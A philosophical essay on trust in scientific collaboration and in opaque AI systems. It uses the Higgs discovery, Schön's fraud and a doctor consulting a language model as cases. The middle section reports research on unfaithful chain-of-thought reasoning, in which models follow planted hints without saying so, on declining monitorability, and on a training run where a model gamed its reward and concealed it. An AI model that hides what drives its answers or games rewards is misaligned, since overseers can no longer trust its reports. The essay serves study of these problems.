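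Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, argues that indirect evidence is often not enough for knowledge. In November 1919 the *New York Times* reported that Arthur Eddington's observations of an eclipse had confirmed Einstein's theory of gravity. Miller imagines two readers, Jekyll and Hyde, in two versions of history. In Jekyll's, Eddington's team did the work properly, while in Hyde's, Eddington left out 18 photographic plates without a good scientific reason, and the full data did not support Einstein. (Historians disagree about whether this happened.) Both men read the same headline and form the same true belief, but Miller thinks only Jekyll knows that Einstein was right. If so, the difference must lie in the evidence Eddington's team had.

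An opponent can deny that Jekyll knows. Miller responds that scientists fairly often claim more than their evidence supports, so many beliefs people normally count as knowledge are like Jekyll's. This may also help the opponent, because the more often scientists overclaim, the luckier Jekyll was to read a headline backed by good evidence.

Miller thinks individuals can know things thanks to evidence that others hold. Some philosophers go further and treat the group itself as the knower. K. Brad Wray allows this for research teams, whose members depend closely on one another, but not for the scientific community as a whole. Karin Knorr-Cetina, who studied physicists at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, suggested that the knower is the experiment itself, including its equipment. Ronald Giere objected that an experiment has no consciousness or intentions. He saw no reason why people who divide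 the work of finding something out must form a single mind that knows it. In *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge*, de Ridder (2014) gives a more modest account, in which knowledge is collective if only a group can justify it.

This dispute matters less to someone deciding only whether to rely on the result. Whoever the knower is, someone must have done each part properly, and the people who combine the parts need some way to tell whether each part was done properly.

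### Work that a colleague could check

How well team members can judge each other's work depends partly on their own expertise. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, distinguishes translucent from opaque dependence. If Dana could test the cameras herself but leaves the test to Ann to save time, her dependence on Ann is translucent. If she lacks the expertise to do the test or to judge properly whether Ann did it well, her dependence is opaque. Many cases fall in between, such as when Dana notices that one of Ann's figures looks odd but can't correct it.

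Wagenknecht also observed research groups at work and found, as Rolin reports in *Trust in Science*, that scientists rarely believe a colleague on trust alone. They ask questions, see how well the colleague answers, and compare what they hear with what they already know. They also consider where the colleague works and publishes, although a famous university is only a rough guide to whether a particular measurement is right.

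Dependence on a colleague's work may be opaque for one member of a team and translucent for another. A theorist can't judge Ann's camera test, but a second camera specialist can. A large team can therefore have someone competent check nearly every part of a result, even if no one could check the whole.

### The Higgs boson

In July 2012 two teams at CERN, called ATLAS and CMS, announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson. Theorists had predicted the Higgs almost fifty years earlier, as part of an explanation of how other particles get their mass. Each team had about 3,000 members and its own detector at the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that smashes protons together.

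A Higgs boson breaks up almost at once, so physicists have to infer it from what it leaves behind. Sometimes this is two photons, or particles of light. If the photons have energies E₁ and E₂ and the angle between their paths is θ, they came from a particle whose mass m satisfies

m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ).

For example, two photons that fly off in opposite directions with 62.5 GeV of energy each give a mass of 125 GeV (physicists use GeV for both energy and mass). Other processes also produce pairs of photons, but the masses calculated from those pairs are spread out smoothly, so a new particle shows up as a bump at one mass.

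Even this short formula draws on several people's work. In CMS, specialists have to calibrate the 75,848 crystals that measure the energies. The angle depends on where the protons collided, which was hard to identify in 2012 because an average of about 19 collisions overlapped each time two bunches of protons crossed. A physicist who studies the final bump may have worked on neither problem. To test the energy measurements, CMS physicists used electrons from the Z boson, a particle whose mass they already knew, much as the gravitational-wave groups had sent known pulses into their bars.

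Both teams review an analysis internally before publishing it. Members who did not work on it form a small committee to question those who did, and a draft then goes to the whole collaboration for comment. An expert on crystals can object to a claim about crystals that most of the other authors could not judge.

Reviewers have more trouble detecting wishful thinking. Physicists must decide which collisions to count, and someone who sees a bump grow after a small change to the rules will be tempted to keep it. Both teams guarded against this with blind analysis, in which researchers settle their methods before looking at the data that could contain the signal. The CMS Collaboration (2012), in *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV*, reports that it formally approved and fixed its procedures first. The ATLAS Collaboration (2012), in *Observation of a New Particle*, describes fixing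 its methods for two searches before looking at the 2012 data. In a third search, it hid the region where the Higgs might appear until its predictions matched the data on known processes well enough.

The physicists knew where to look because both teams had seen a weaker excess near 125 GeV in the 2011 data. But they could not adjust their methods to make the excess reappear in the new data.

By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only when an excess reaches five standard deviations. CMS reported 5.0 and ATLAS reported 5.9. If there were no new particle, chance would produce an excess at least that large at a given mass about once in 3.5 million tries for CMS and once in 600 million for ATLAS. A chance excess is more likely to appear somewhere when a search covers many masses. With 50 separate places to look, for example, a one-in-a-thousand fluctuation will turn up somewhere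 about 5 per cent of the time.

These odds allow for the measurement errors the physicists knew about, but an unnoticed detector fault could still produce a false bump. The second team helps most with this problem, because CMS measured photon energy with lead tungstate crystals and ATLAS used liquid argon, so the same fault was unlikely to affect both. CMS put the mass at 125.3 GeV and ATLAS at 126.0, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6, so the two figures agree well.

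The teams were not fully independent, because they used the same collider, shared some simulation programs and had developed their statistical methods together. It is hard to see how a mistake in any of these would create a narrow bump at the same mass in two different detectors, but chance can occasionally produce one. In December 2015 both teams reported a much weaker excess of photon pairs near 750 GeV, which disappeared in 2016 when they had more data.

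### What keeps colleagues honest

Blind analysis helps honest people avoid fooling themselves, but it does much less to stop a colleague from inventing data. In 1991 Hardwig argued that scientists have to depend on one another's character. A good source is honest, competent and careful, and can judge the limits of their knowledge.

Others think self-interest can do much to keep scientists honest. Scientists spend years in training, where they learn the standards of their field while watched by people who could report them. A good reputation brings them jobs and collaborators, which they may lose if they cheat. They also have to keep records that other experts can inspect. Miller and Freiman describe a 1987 argument by Michel Blais, who compared research to a repeated game. If scientists cooperate with reliable colleagues and punish unreliable ones, honesty should benefit each scientist in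 the long run.

Karen Frost-Arnold replied that this works only if other people detect and punish cheating. Rolin explains that peer reviewers judge whether a paper is original and well argued, but do not audit every stage of the research. Junior scientists can rarely punish a senior one. Closer monitoring might catch more cheats, but it could also make honest people feel distrusted and try less hard to deserve trust. Frost-Arnold notes that many scientists, especially junior ones, therefore look for evidence of a person's character before agreeing to work together. Hardwig concluded that no institutions are "people-proof".

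Inspectors and reviewers don't remove the need for trust, since someone has to trust them too. Koskinen accepts this picture of science and bases her doubts about AI on it.

Colleagues also need to agree on which mistakes to risk. According to Torsten Wilholt, trusting researchers partly means trusting them to follow their field's conventions on this. One such convention is the five-standard-deviation rule. A stricter rule would mean fewer false discoveries but more missed ones.

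### Jan Hendrik Schön

Jan Hendrik Schön joined Bell Labs, an industrial laboratory in New Jersey, in 1998. He soon reported remarkable results, including transistors made from a single layer of molecules. In 2001 he produced a paper about every eight days, often with respected co-authors, and won prizes.

Many laboratories tried and failed to reproduce his results. This did not expose him, because people could suppose that he was more skilled or had better equipment. They often credited a machine for coating crystals at his old university in Konstanz. People could explain the failure of Galileo's critics to see Jupiter's moons in the same way.

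In the spring of 2002, physicists including Lydia Sohn at Princeton and Paul McEuen at Cornell noticed that Schön's graphs of different experiments contained identical noise. Noise is small random variation, so two experiments should not produce the same pattern. Anyone could see the match by comparing the published graphs. Like the time-zone mistake in Weber's work on gravitational waves, it counted against Schön whether or not his claims about physics were true.

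Bell Labs appointed a committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. That September, the committee reported that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined, in work from 1998 to 2001. He had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his original data, saying his computer lacked space. None of his colleagues had witnessed the most important measurements. Bell Labs dismissed him, and *Science* and *Nature* together retracted 15 of his papers.

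The committee cleared Schön's co-authors of misconduct. Some of them were expert enough to judge his measurements, so in Wagenknecht's terms their dependence on him was not fully opaque. They could have asked to see an experiment or the original data years earlier. Schön also did nearly all the measurements and analysis himself. Nobody in ATLAS or CMS could do that, so a physicist would have needed accomplices in both teams to fake the Higgs boson.

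Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, quotes a senior scientist who had a similar experience. After a junior researcher in her laboratory produced exciting early results, she stopped reviewing his original data, and he turned out to have made data up. Machery concludes that scientists do not need to trust one another. They can rely on colleagues in a weak sense, assuming that a colleague is able to do the work and is trying to, but not that the colleague has succeeded. Baseball managers rely on their players this way, since even the best batters fail more often than they hit.

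But a measurement may need every contribution to be right, unlike a baseball team, which can win when most of its batters fail. If a measurement depends on 20 contributions, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 36 per cent. So Machery's advice can work only if colleagues keep checking one another's contributions, which the senior scientist had stopped doing.

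## What exactly is hidden when an AI reasons?

Schön's colleagues could have exposed him earlier by asking to see his original data. A doctor who doubts an AI system's advice to change a patient's medicine may also want to see how the system arrived at it, but several different things could be hidden from her. She may not know what general rule the system has learned about such patients, or what it computed for this one. If the system shows its reasoning, she may not know whether that reasoning matches the computation. The company that runs the system may also be withholding information. It could publish that information, but it can't publish the rule the system has learned, because it doesn't know the rule either.

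### From question to answer

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software splits the doctor's question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers of arithmetic, where the weights determine how much each token affects the others. These layers produce intermediate numbers called activations. The last layer gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

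Nobody writes the rules that a finished model follows. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts existing text better. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reasoning models write a chain of thought before the answer. Suppose someone asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:50 and takes 85 minutes. The model might write that an hour after 14:50 is 15:50 and that 25 minutes more makes 16:15. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the model can use the written "15:50" in the next step, as a person would use scratch paper. But the model's activations may already have contained 16:15 before it wrote the first word. The text would then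 look the same, even though the model didn't need it to find the answer.

### The rule and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel describes three kinds of knowledge about a computer system. Functional transparency means knowing its algorithm, the general rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data. People can have one kind without the others. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody would discover this by studying the algorithm or the code.

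The rule is easy to see in a tiny network that receives 1 or 0 for fever and 1 or 0 for cough, adds them, and outputs 1 if the total is above 1.5. It picks out patients who have both symptoms. Larger networks combine thousands of such sums. Creel points out that someone with the weights and input could, at least for smaller networks, trace every unit's response to a picture and predict how the network will classify it. That person still wouldn't know why the classification was right or how much each unit contributed. Engineers don't understand the algorithm the network learned, even though they understand the one that trained it.

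A company can therefore keep a complete record of how its model produced an answer without understanding it. The Riemann proof was also complete and too long to read, but a program could check that each step followed from earlier ones. A program that checked every multiplication in a language model would show only that the arithmetic was right, not whether the medicine was sound.

Creel gives an example from CMS, one of the two teams that found the Higgs boson. Its detector picks up about 600 million collisions a second, but the team can keep only about 100 of them. When physicists considered using neural networks to choose which to keep, some called the idea "a nightmare", because nobody could reconstruct why the network had discarded a collision. A mistake would also be hard to find later, since the discarded data would be gone.

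Florian Boge and Paul Grünke asked whether AI is more deeply opaque than older technology. They added a third level, fundamental opacity, to Humphreys's opacity and essential opacity. In fundamental opacity, nobody at all can know every relevant element. Boge's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* summarises their answer that all three levels can occur without AI. Even the manufacturers of a measuring instrument know only some of the details of how it works, and they rely partly on practical experience. Interactions between parts from different makers add uncertainty, even when there are only a few parts.

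Boge nevertheless thinks AI adds a new kind of opacity, because people may not know what a network has learned. He describes a 2018 study in which physicists trained a network to tell collisions involving new particles from those involving known ones. When they removed information about the masses of certain short-lived particles from the data, the network failed. It had apparently learned those masses from the data. But the physicists knew what to remove because they used the same masses in their own work. This test would be much harder to design if a network relied on a quantity that nobody had thought of. Thermometer makers never had this problem, because they chose the liquid for its response to warmth.

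### Does the written reasoning match the computation?

A chain of thought seems to give the doctor an easier way to see how the AI reached its answer, since she can read it. Researchers call it faithful if it accurately reports what led to the answer. They often test this by planting something that might influence the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often to earn rewards, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

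Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints were in words, and models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times after seeing one of these. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought showed that the answer depended on the hint. It judged that 69.7 per cent did, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Young also used a second method, which passed any chain of thought containing phrases such as "professor said" and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

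| What the hint said about the answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it in the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

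The results of the two methods differ most for the professor. The reasoning usually mentioned him, but in many cases Claude did not think it showed that the answer depended on him. For example, a chain of thought might include the professor's opinion and a statement that the problem will be worked out independently, then end with the professor's answer. Such reasoning counts as faithful only if mentioning the professor is enough.

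The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, far above the earlier 39 per cent, and Young thinks one likely reason is that the new hints were more explicit. The test may also make some models look less faithful than they are, because a model that switched to the hinted answer by chance would be right not to credit the hint. The percentages are a poor measure of how faithful a model is in general, but the hints clearly influenced many answers without the reasoning making this plain.

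Users are even less likely to find out if they see only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Companies decide how much of the reasoning outsiders can read. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave developers who used its reasoning models only summaries of the chain of thought, while some of Anthropic's models left it out by default. A summary could easily drop the sentence about the professor. Creel leaves this kind of secrecy out of her analysis because it doesn't affect the people who build the systems, but it may matter to the doctor as much as any of the others.

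### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations to find out what it is computing. One tool is a probe, a small program that learns to predict something, such as the model's final answer, from the activations.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to detect when two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, had settled on an answer. For comparison, another AI model acted as a monitor, reading the chain of thought as it grew and reporting which answer, if any, the text had reached. On fairly easy questions that mostly required recall, the probe could predict the final answer well from the beginning, long before the monitor could, while the models went on writing as though they were still deciding. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the monitor both started near chance and improved gradually. The paper also measured the difference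 between their rates of improvement, with 0 meaning that they kept pace. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. GPT-OSS-120B's scores were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227.

They also tried stopping the models as soon as a probe could predict the answer with high confidence. This cut the text by up to 80 per cent on the easy questions and 30 per cent on the hard ones, with similar accuracy, so most of the text on easy questions was not needed to reach the answer. But signs of hesitation, such as going back to correct a step, appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large change, which suggests the text reflected some real uncertainty.

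A probe may find information in the activations that the model doesn't use. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested for this by steering, or changing the activations while the model runs. It first showed that a probe could often predict the answer before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations in the direction the probe had identified then changed the model's answer. When steered to a wrong answer, the model sometimes wrote false premises that supported the answer, and sometimes true ones that didn't. Often the premises were false and didn't support the answer either.

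For some simple tasks, researchers can recover much more of the computation. In 2025, an Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of activations estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two results to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

Other techniques need no access to the activations. Creel describes LIME, which studies a system's outputs for cases close to the one in question and fits a simple weighted formula to them. The formula might indicate that a diagnosis of flu depended mainly on a headache and a sneeze. Like the formula researchers built to imitate the Illinois judges, it can match the system's behaviour without working in the same way.

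These tools are most useful when researchers already know what to look for. Boppana and colleagues' probes had to distinguish only four possible answers. Advice about a patient's medicine could depend on hundreds of considerations, and researchers may not have thought to build a probe for the one that mattered.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Boppana and colleagues' results suggest that a chain of thought is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. As models improve, they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this on 43 sets of problems by estimating how long people typically need for problems that a model gets right half the time. Without a chain of thought, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got half right when the problems take people about three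 minutes. That time has roughly doubled every year since 2019 and would reach about 24 minutes in three years if the trend continued.

Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes in how OpenAI builds its models. They found that models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, a model's ability to control what its chain of thought shows. Measuring controllability or reasoning without a chain of thought doesn't test faithfulness directly, and Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but they still expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their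 reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Developers can make the problem worse by rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought. Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines a small training run of this kind. The model sometimes cheated by earning its reward without doing the task properly. The share of these cheats that its reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, that share stayed about the same.

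But the decline may not be inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's answer. This made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, and it helped even when other training had made a model's reasoning less informative. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, found that reading the chain of thought caught bad behaviour better than watching actions alone. A single revealing sentence may be enough for someone looking for a warning sign, but a doctor who wants to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones needs a fuller and more accurate account.

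### Do people know their own reasons?

People also give reasons that did not produce their decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson report an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but almost four times as many people chose the rightmost pair as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their judgements, and instead explain them with the same plausible theories an onlooker would use.

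Young's sixth hint tested AI models in a similar way, by moving the wrong answer to the top of the list. It changed only 186 answers, compared with 3,232 for the hint about the answer key, so the models were not very susceptible to answer order.

People are sometimes right about their reasons, and the stockings experiment doesn't show otherwise. Someone who works out a train's arrival time in her head can usually say that she added the hour first. Her steps are conscious and each depends on the previous one, much as a model depends on its scratch paper for a hard question. People seem least reliable when explaining quick impressions, such as which stockings look best or which job applicant seems right.

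In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that many proposed regulations set a double standard. As Ross reports, they thought the rules would require more transparency from AI than people normally require from one another, and more than is necessary. Nobody asks a judge for a record of her brain activity before accepting a ruling. She gives reasons that others can assess, although something she didn't notice may have swayed her. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that holding AI to a higher standard is appropriate.

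Ross thinks both sides should have compared AI with specialists, whose reasons may make sense only to other specialists, rather than with ordinary people. On this view, people want transparency mainly because it helps them decide whether to trust something, and other evidence of trustworthiness could serve the same purpose.

Supporters of a higher standard can reply that human errors are familiar. Hospitals know that tired doctors make mistakes, so they can limit shifts and have colleagues check their work. They have had much less time to learn what causes a language model's mistakes, and the cause may be something no doctor would think of, such as a stray tag in a patient's file. If they don't know where errors are likely, they can't tell which answers to check most carefully. Experience should help, but some of it may become useless whenever a company replaces the model.

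They can also point out that people can be questioned. So can language models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. But a model's reply is more text from the same process and may be no more accurate than the chain of thought. The shoppers' replies were no better. When questioning exposes a person's mistake, it is often because the questioner can compare the answers with something else, such as a laboratory notebook or a colleague's memory. Schön's investigators could see that his data were missing, so they did not have to rely on his account.

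In one respect, AI is easier to examine than people are. Researchers can show a model the same loan application a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name, without it remembering the earlier versions, as a loan officer would. This works provided the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers can also study the model's activations.

Critics who reject AI merely because its stated reasons might not be its real ones are applying a double standard, since the same is true of people. This is a less convincing reason to check an AI system no more than a colleague, because people know much more about how colleagues go wrong. Better tests could narrow that gap in knowledge, but many of them require access to the model's weights or full chain of thought, which only the company can grant for most leading models.

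## Is an AI relied on as an instrument, as an expert or as something new?

Suppose a doctor's patient has been tired and losing weight for months. The patient's skin has darkened, and a blood test shows low sodium and high potassium. The doctor types this into a language model, which gives the most likely cause as Addison's disease, a rare condition in which the adrenal glands make too little of certain hormones. The model lists the findings that fit and suggests a hormone test.

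If she thinks of the model as a kind of thermometer, she should ask whether anyone has calibrated it, and if she thinks of it as a kind of specialist, she should ask about its competence and its reasons. Duede argues that neither comparison explains what justifies relying on deep learning, the method behind language models and most other leading AI systems. He accepts that scientists can reasonably rely on it, but he goes through the familiar grounds for reliance and tries to show that none of them applies to deep learning.

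### Duede's argument by elimination

The simplest reason to rely on a neural network is past success. The record of deep learning as a whole is little help, because nobody knows how many failed networks scientists have thrown away. Developers can test a particular network on cases left out of its training data, but Duede thinks a good score is not enough. Training on the same data can produce many networks with equally good scores that behave differently in practice. Tests can also miss rare cases. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, for example, a test on 5,000 randomly chosen people has about a 61 per cent chance of including nobody who has it. Scientists can't inspect the network to find out where it would fail. If they could, they might be able to allow for these problems.

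Other tools depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, an electric field runs across a tube of gas. A particle of radiation knocks an electron loose, that electron frees others, and the resulting avalanche makes a pulse of current, as long as the voltage is high enough. A neural network also runs on a physical machine, but Duede points out that its reliability does not come from the electronics, since someone with enough time could do the same arithmetic on paper and get the same answer. The answer comes from a mathematical function, and he sees no direct causal connection between that function and the world.

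Simulations and trained networks are both mathematical, but people know which principles a simulation applies and when those principles hold. With a trained network, people know the arithmetic but not which principles, if any, the arithmetic implements.

The remaining comparison is with experts. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed the work. Duede calls these higher-order reasons, which are reasons to think that good first-order reasons, in this case the proof, exist. Like Hardwig, he thinks the chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. He is willing to suppose that networks have reasons for their outputs, but nobody can examine them. Researchers can guess at them with tools such as LIME, but they don't need such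 tools with a colleague, who can explain their own reasons.

Duede concludes that any justification for relying on deep learning must be of a new kind. He thinks it may come from experiments on the networks themselves, with methods that scientists developed for studying nature. Justifying reliance on an instrument by experimenting on it is less new than he suggests, since Regnault did this with thermometers in the 1840s by changing the glass and the density of the air. But Regnault knew which features were likely to matter, and researchers who study a network often do not.

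### Does a network lack a causal link to the world?

The claim that networks have no direct causal link to the world is the weakest part of the argument. When a network checks a chest X-ray for tumours, every step from tumour to output is physical. A tumour absorbs some of the rays, which changes the image, which changes the numbers that enter the network and often its output. If "direct" means that no fitted function comes between the world and the reading, many ordinary instruments also lack a direct link. A pulse oximeter, for example, relies on a formula that manufacturers fitted to data from volunteers.

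A better objection is that nobody knows which features of the world the network is responding to. Koskinen describes a 2018 experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. Image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, almost regardless of the lighting, the camera angle or what else was there. The patch caused the label quite dependably, but the link had nothing to do with toasters. Similarly, a network for reading X-rays might respond to a mark that one hospital prints on its images.

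Instruments also differ from networks in how they behave between the cases people have tested. If a mercury thermometer is accurate at 40 and 60 degrees, it is unlikely to be badly wrong at 50, because mercury expands smoothly. The oximeters that misled doctors about patients with darker skin were off by about a point on average, in a consistent direction. A network can be right about one picture and badly wrong about another that looks almost the same to a person. A physical link therefore matters less than knowing how the output changes with conditions.

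A language model's link to the patient is much less direct than the X-ray network's. The darkened skin can affect the answer only if the doctor notices it and types it in. The model learned about Addison's disease from text, much of which goes back to people who had examined patients. It is roughly like a colleague who has read a great deal and gives advice by telephone. If the doctor wants to treat the answer as an instrument reading, she needs to know how accurate the model is with descriptions like hers, including incomplete ones. A test on carefully written cases from a medical journal would not measure this.

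Duede's claim about principles has held up better. In 2022 he saw no good reason to believe that networks contain general rules people could understand. In 2025 the Anthropic team that traced how a language model adds two numbers also traced how it went from reported symptoms to possible diagnoses, so people can at least partly recover some of a network's methods. But explaining how a model reached particular answers falls well short of knowing the general rules it follows for all patients. His argument does not cover all of AI, however. Peters points out that many systems in scientific use, such as decision trees and linear regression, are simple enough to read and often predict as well as deep networks when the data are already in meaningful categories. If a short formula using five blood values could detect Addison's disease equally well, the doctor would have little reason to use an opaque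 system.

### Do language models give reasons?

The networks Duede discussed mostly produced predictions and classifications, so there was nothing like an expert's explanation to examine. The doctor's language model has given her such an explanation. Low sodium, high potassium and darkened skin point towards Addison's disease, and she can confirm this in a textbook. These findings are good first-order reasons for the diagnosis even if something else led the model to its answer, just as a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the mathematician thought of it.

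If she can fully assess the reasons, though, she is hardly relying on the model any more. It gave her an idea, which she believes because of the evidence. She would be equally justified if she had found the same explanation in an anonymous note.

A doctor who reads a model's explanation of a diagnosis still depends on the model for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose it cites low sodium and high potassium, but the patient takes a drug that can cause both. The reasons given would still be true, but they would support the diagnosis less strongly. When a specialist gives reasons, the doctor normally assumes that the specialist has considered the common alternatives and would have mentioned a serious one. The doctor knows how specialists train and what colleagues would think of one who forgot to ask about drugs. She can ask the model whether it took drugs into account, and the answer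 may be useful, but it doesn't show how often the model fails to account for them when nobody asks.

So deep learning can now offer reasons that some people can evaluate. Duede's point about higher-order reasons still applies, but more narrowly, to people such as a doctor who can't judge the model's explanation herself. She needs grounds for thinking that the model's explanations are usually sound and complete, and good writing is poor evidence of that. She would have to get the evidence from tests, so she would still be relying on the model's record.

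### Who can answer for the diagnosis?

Koskinen focuses on trust in the people behind a tool rather than in the tool itself. She uses "necessary trust view" for the position, common since Hardwig, that scientists must trust colleagues whose work they cannot check. When scientists use an unfamiliar instrument, they trust the people who designed and built it. Not even the developers of a deep learning system understand how it reaches its results, so she thinks nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it.

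This responsibility includes value judgements. Someone who sets the threshold for a blood test has to decide how many healthy people to alarm in order to miss fewer sick ones. A doctor who thinks the threshold is wrong can find out who chose it and argue with them. A language model may in effect have thresholds too. Perhaps it usually mentions Addison's disease when the chance is 30 per cent and leaves it out when the chance is 5 per cent. Quite possibly nobody chose those numbers or knows what they are.

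One might try to solve the problem by treating the doctor and the model as a single agent, with the doctor answering for both. Koskinen looks for support for this in earlier work on people and their instruments. Ronald Giere thought that the Hubble space telescope and its staff formed one system for producing knowledge, but that only the staff were agents, since only they could deserve praise or blame. His account works for a telescope because someone is responsible for understanding each part. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow a person and a tool to form one agent if the person can respond when something goes wrong. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but not if it made a subtler mistake. Similarly, the doctor would probably not notice a wrong diagnosis that sounded plausible.

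Andy Clark sees no reason to require people to monitor a tool that has become part of their thinking, because they do not monitor their own memories as they use them. Koskinen answers that scientists do not trust memory so readily. Historians, for example, question recollections because they know the many ways memory fails. A scientific claim needs a public justification that does not depend on what went on in anyone's head, and a claim produced by an opaque system may not have one.

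The doctor can check the model's suggestion independently, since the hormone test can confirm Addison's disease without the model. Koskinen agrees with another of Duede's papers that opacity does no harm when scientists use AI only to suggest ideas and then justify them separately. But this applies only to ideas the model suggests. A false suggestion of Addison's disease leads to one unnecessary hormone test. If the model had wrongly left the disease off its list, the doctor might never have ordered the test, and she would have been relying on the model without noticing.

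Jakob Ortmann, in *Of opaque oracles*, argues that no one has to understand the system, as long as trustworthy researchers have shown that it is reliable in the context where people use it. The doctor would then need a sound study of this model on patients like hers, by people she has reason to believe. She would still be trusting people, but they would be the testers rather than the designers. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) also accepts that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque, arguing that it need not belong to any individual.

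The disagreement between Koskinen and *Of opaque oracles* matters most for cases unlike those tested. Someone who understands mercury can warn a traveller that a mercury thermometer will freeze at about −39 °C, even if nobody has taken one to Siberia, while a tester who knows only the thermometer's results can't. But understanding doesn't always help, since the makers of oximeters knew how blood absorbs light and still sold devices that worked less well on darker skin. Ortmann seems right that good tests can justify reliance without understanding, but the "context" has to be fairly narrow. Doctors can ask a language model about any disease in any words, so it is hard to say where one context stops and another begins.

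### Responsibility without understanding

Peters thinks Koskinen asks too much of the person who takes responsibility for a system. As he reads her, that person must know everything relevant about how the system produces its outputs. He proposes a weaker requirement, that the person be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

Peters gives two examples of responsibility without full understanding. Parents do not fully understand why their three-year-old does things, and the child's brain is more complicated than any existing AI, yet they are commonly liable if the child damages something. Similarly, a researcher can't observe all the processes behind her own conclusions. If responsibility required full understanding, she could not take responsibility for her own work, which Peters considers absurd.

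Peters's example of the child does not show enough to support his argument. Parents can owe their neighbours for a window their child broke, but that gives no one a reason to believe what the child says about medicine. A company that promises to pay for its model's mistakes gives a doctor some evidence that it expects few of them, but compensation does not make the diagnosis more likely to be right. The example of the researcher is much stronger. Other scientists do rely on her conclusions, and they can because she has training, follows reporting rules and works among people who check results. Peters argues that developers can put similar controls around an opaque model and that independent auditors can check those controls.

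He concedes that people can adjust their future behaviour to fit the reasons they have given, and he thought the explanation systems of 2024 could not. But he says developers can make such adjustments for a model. He also worries that if, as Koskinen argues, nobody can be fully responsible for an opaque system, the companies that build and sell it may seem to have an excuse.

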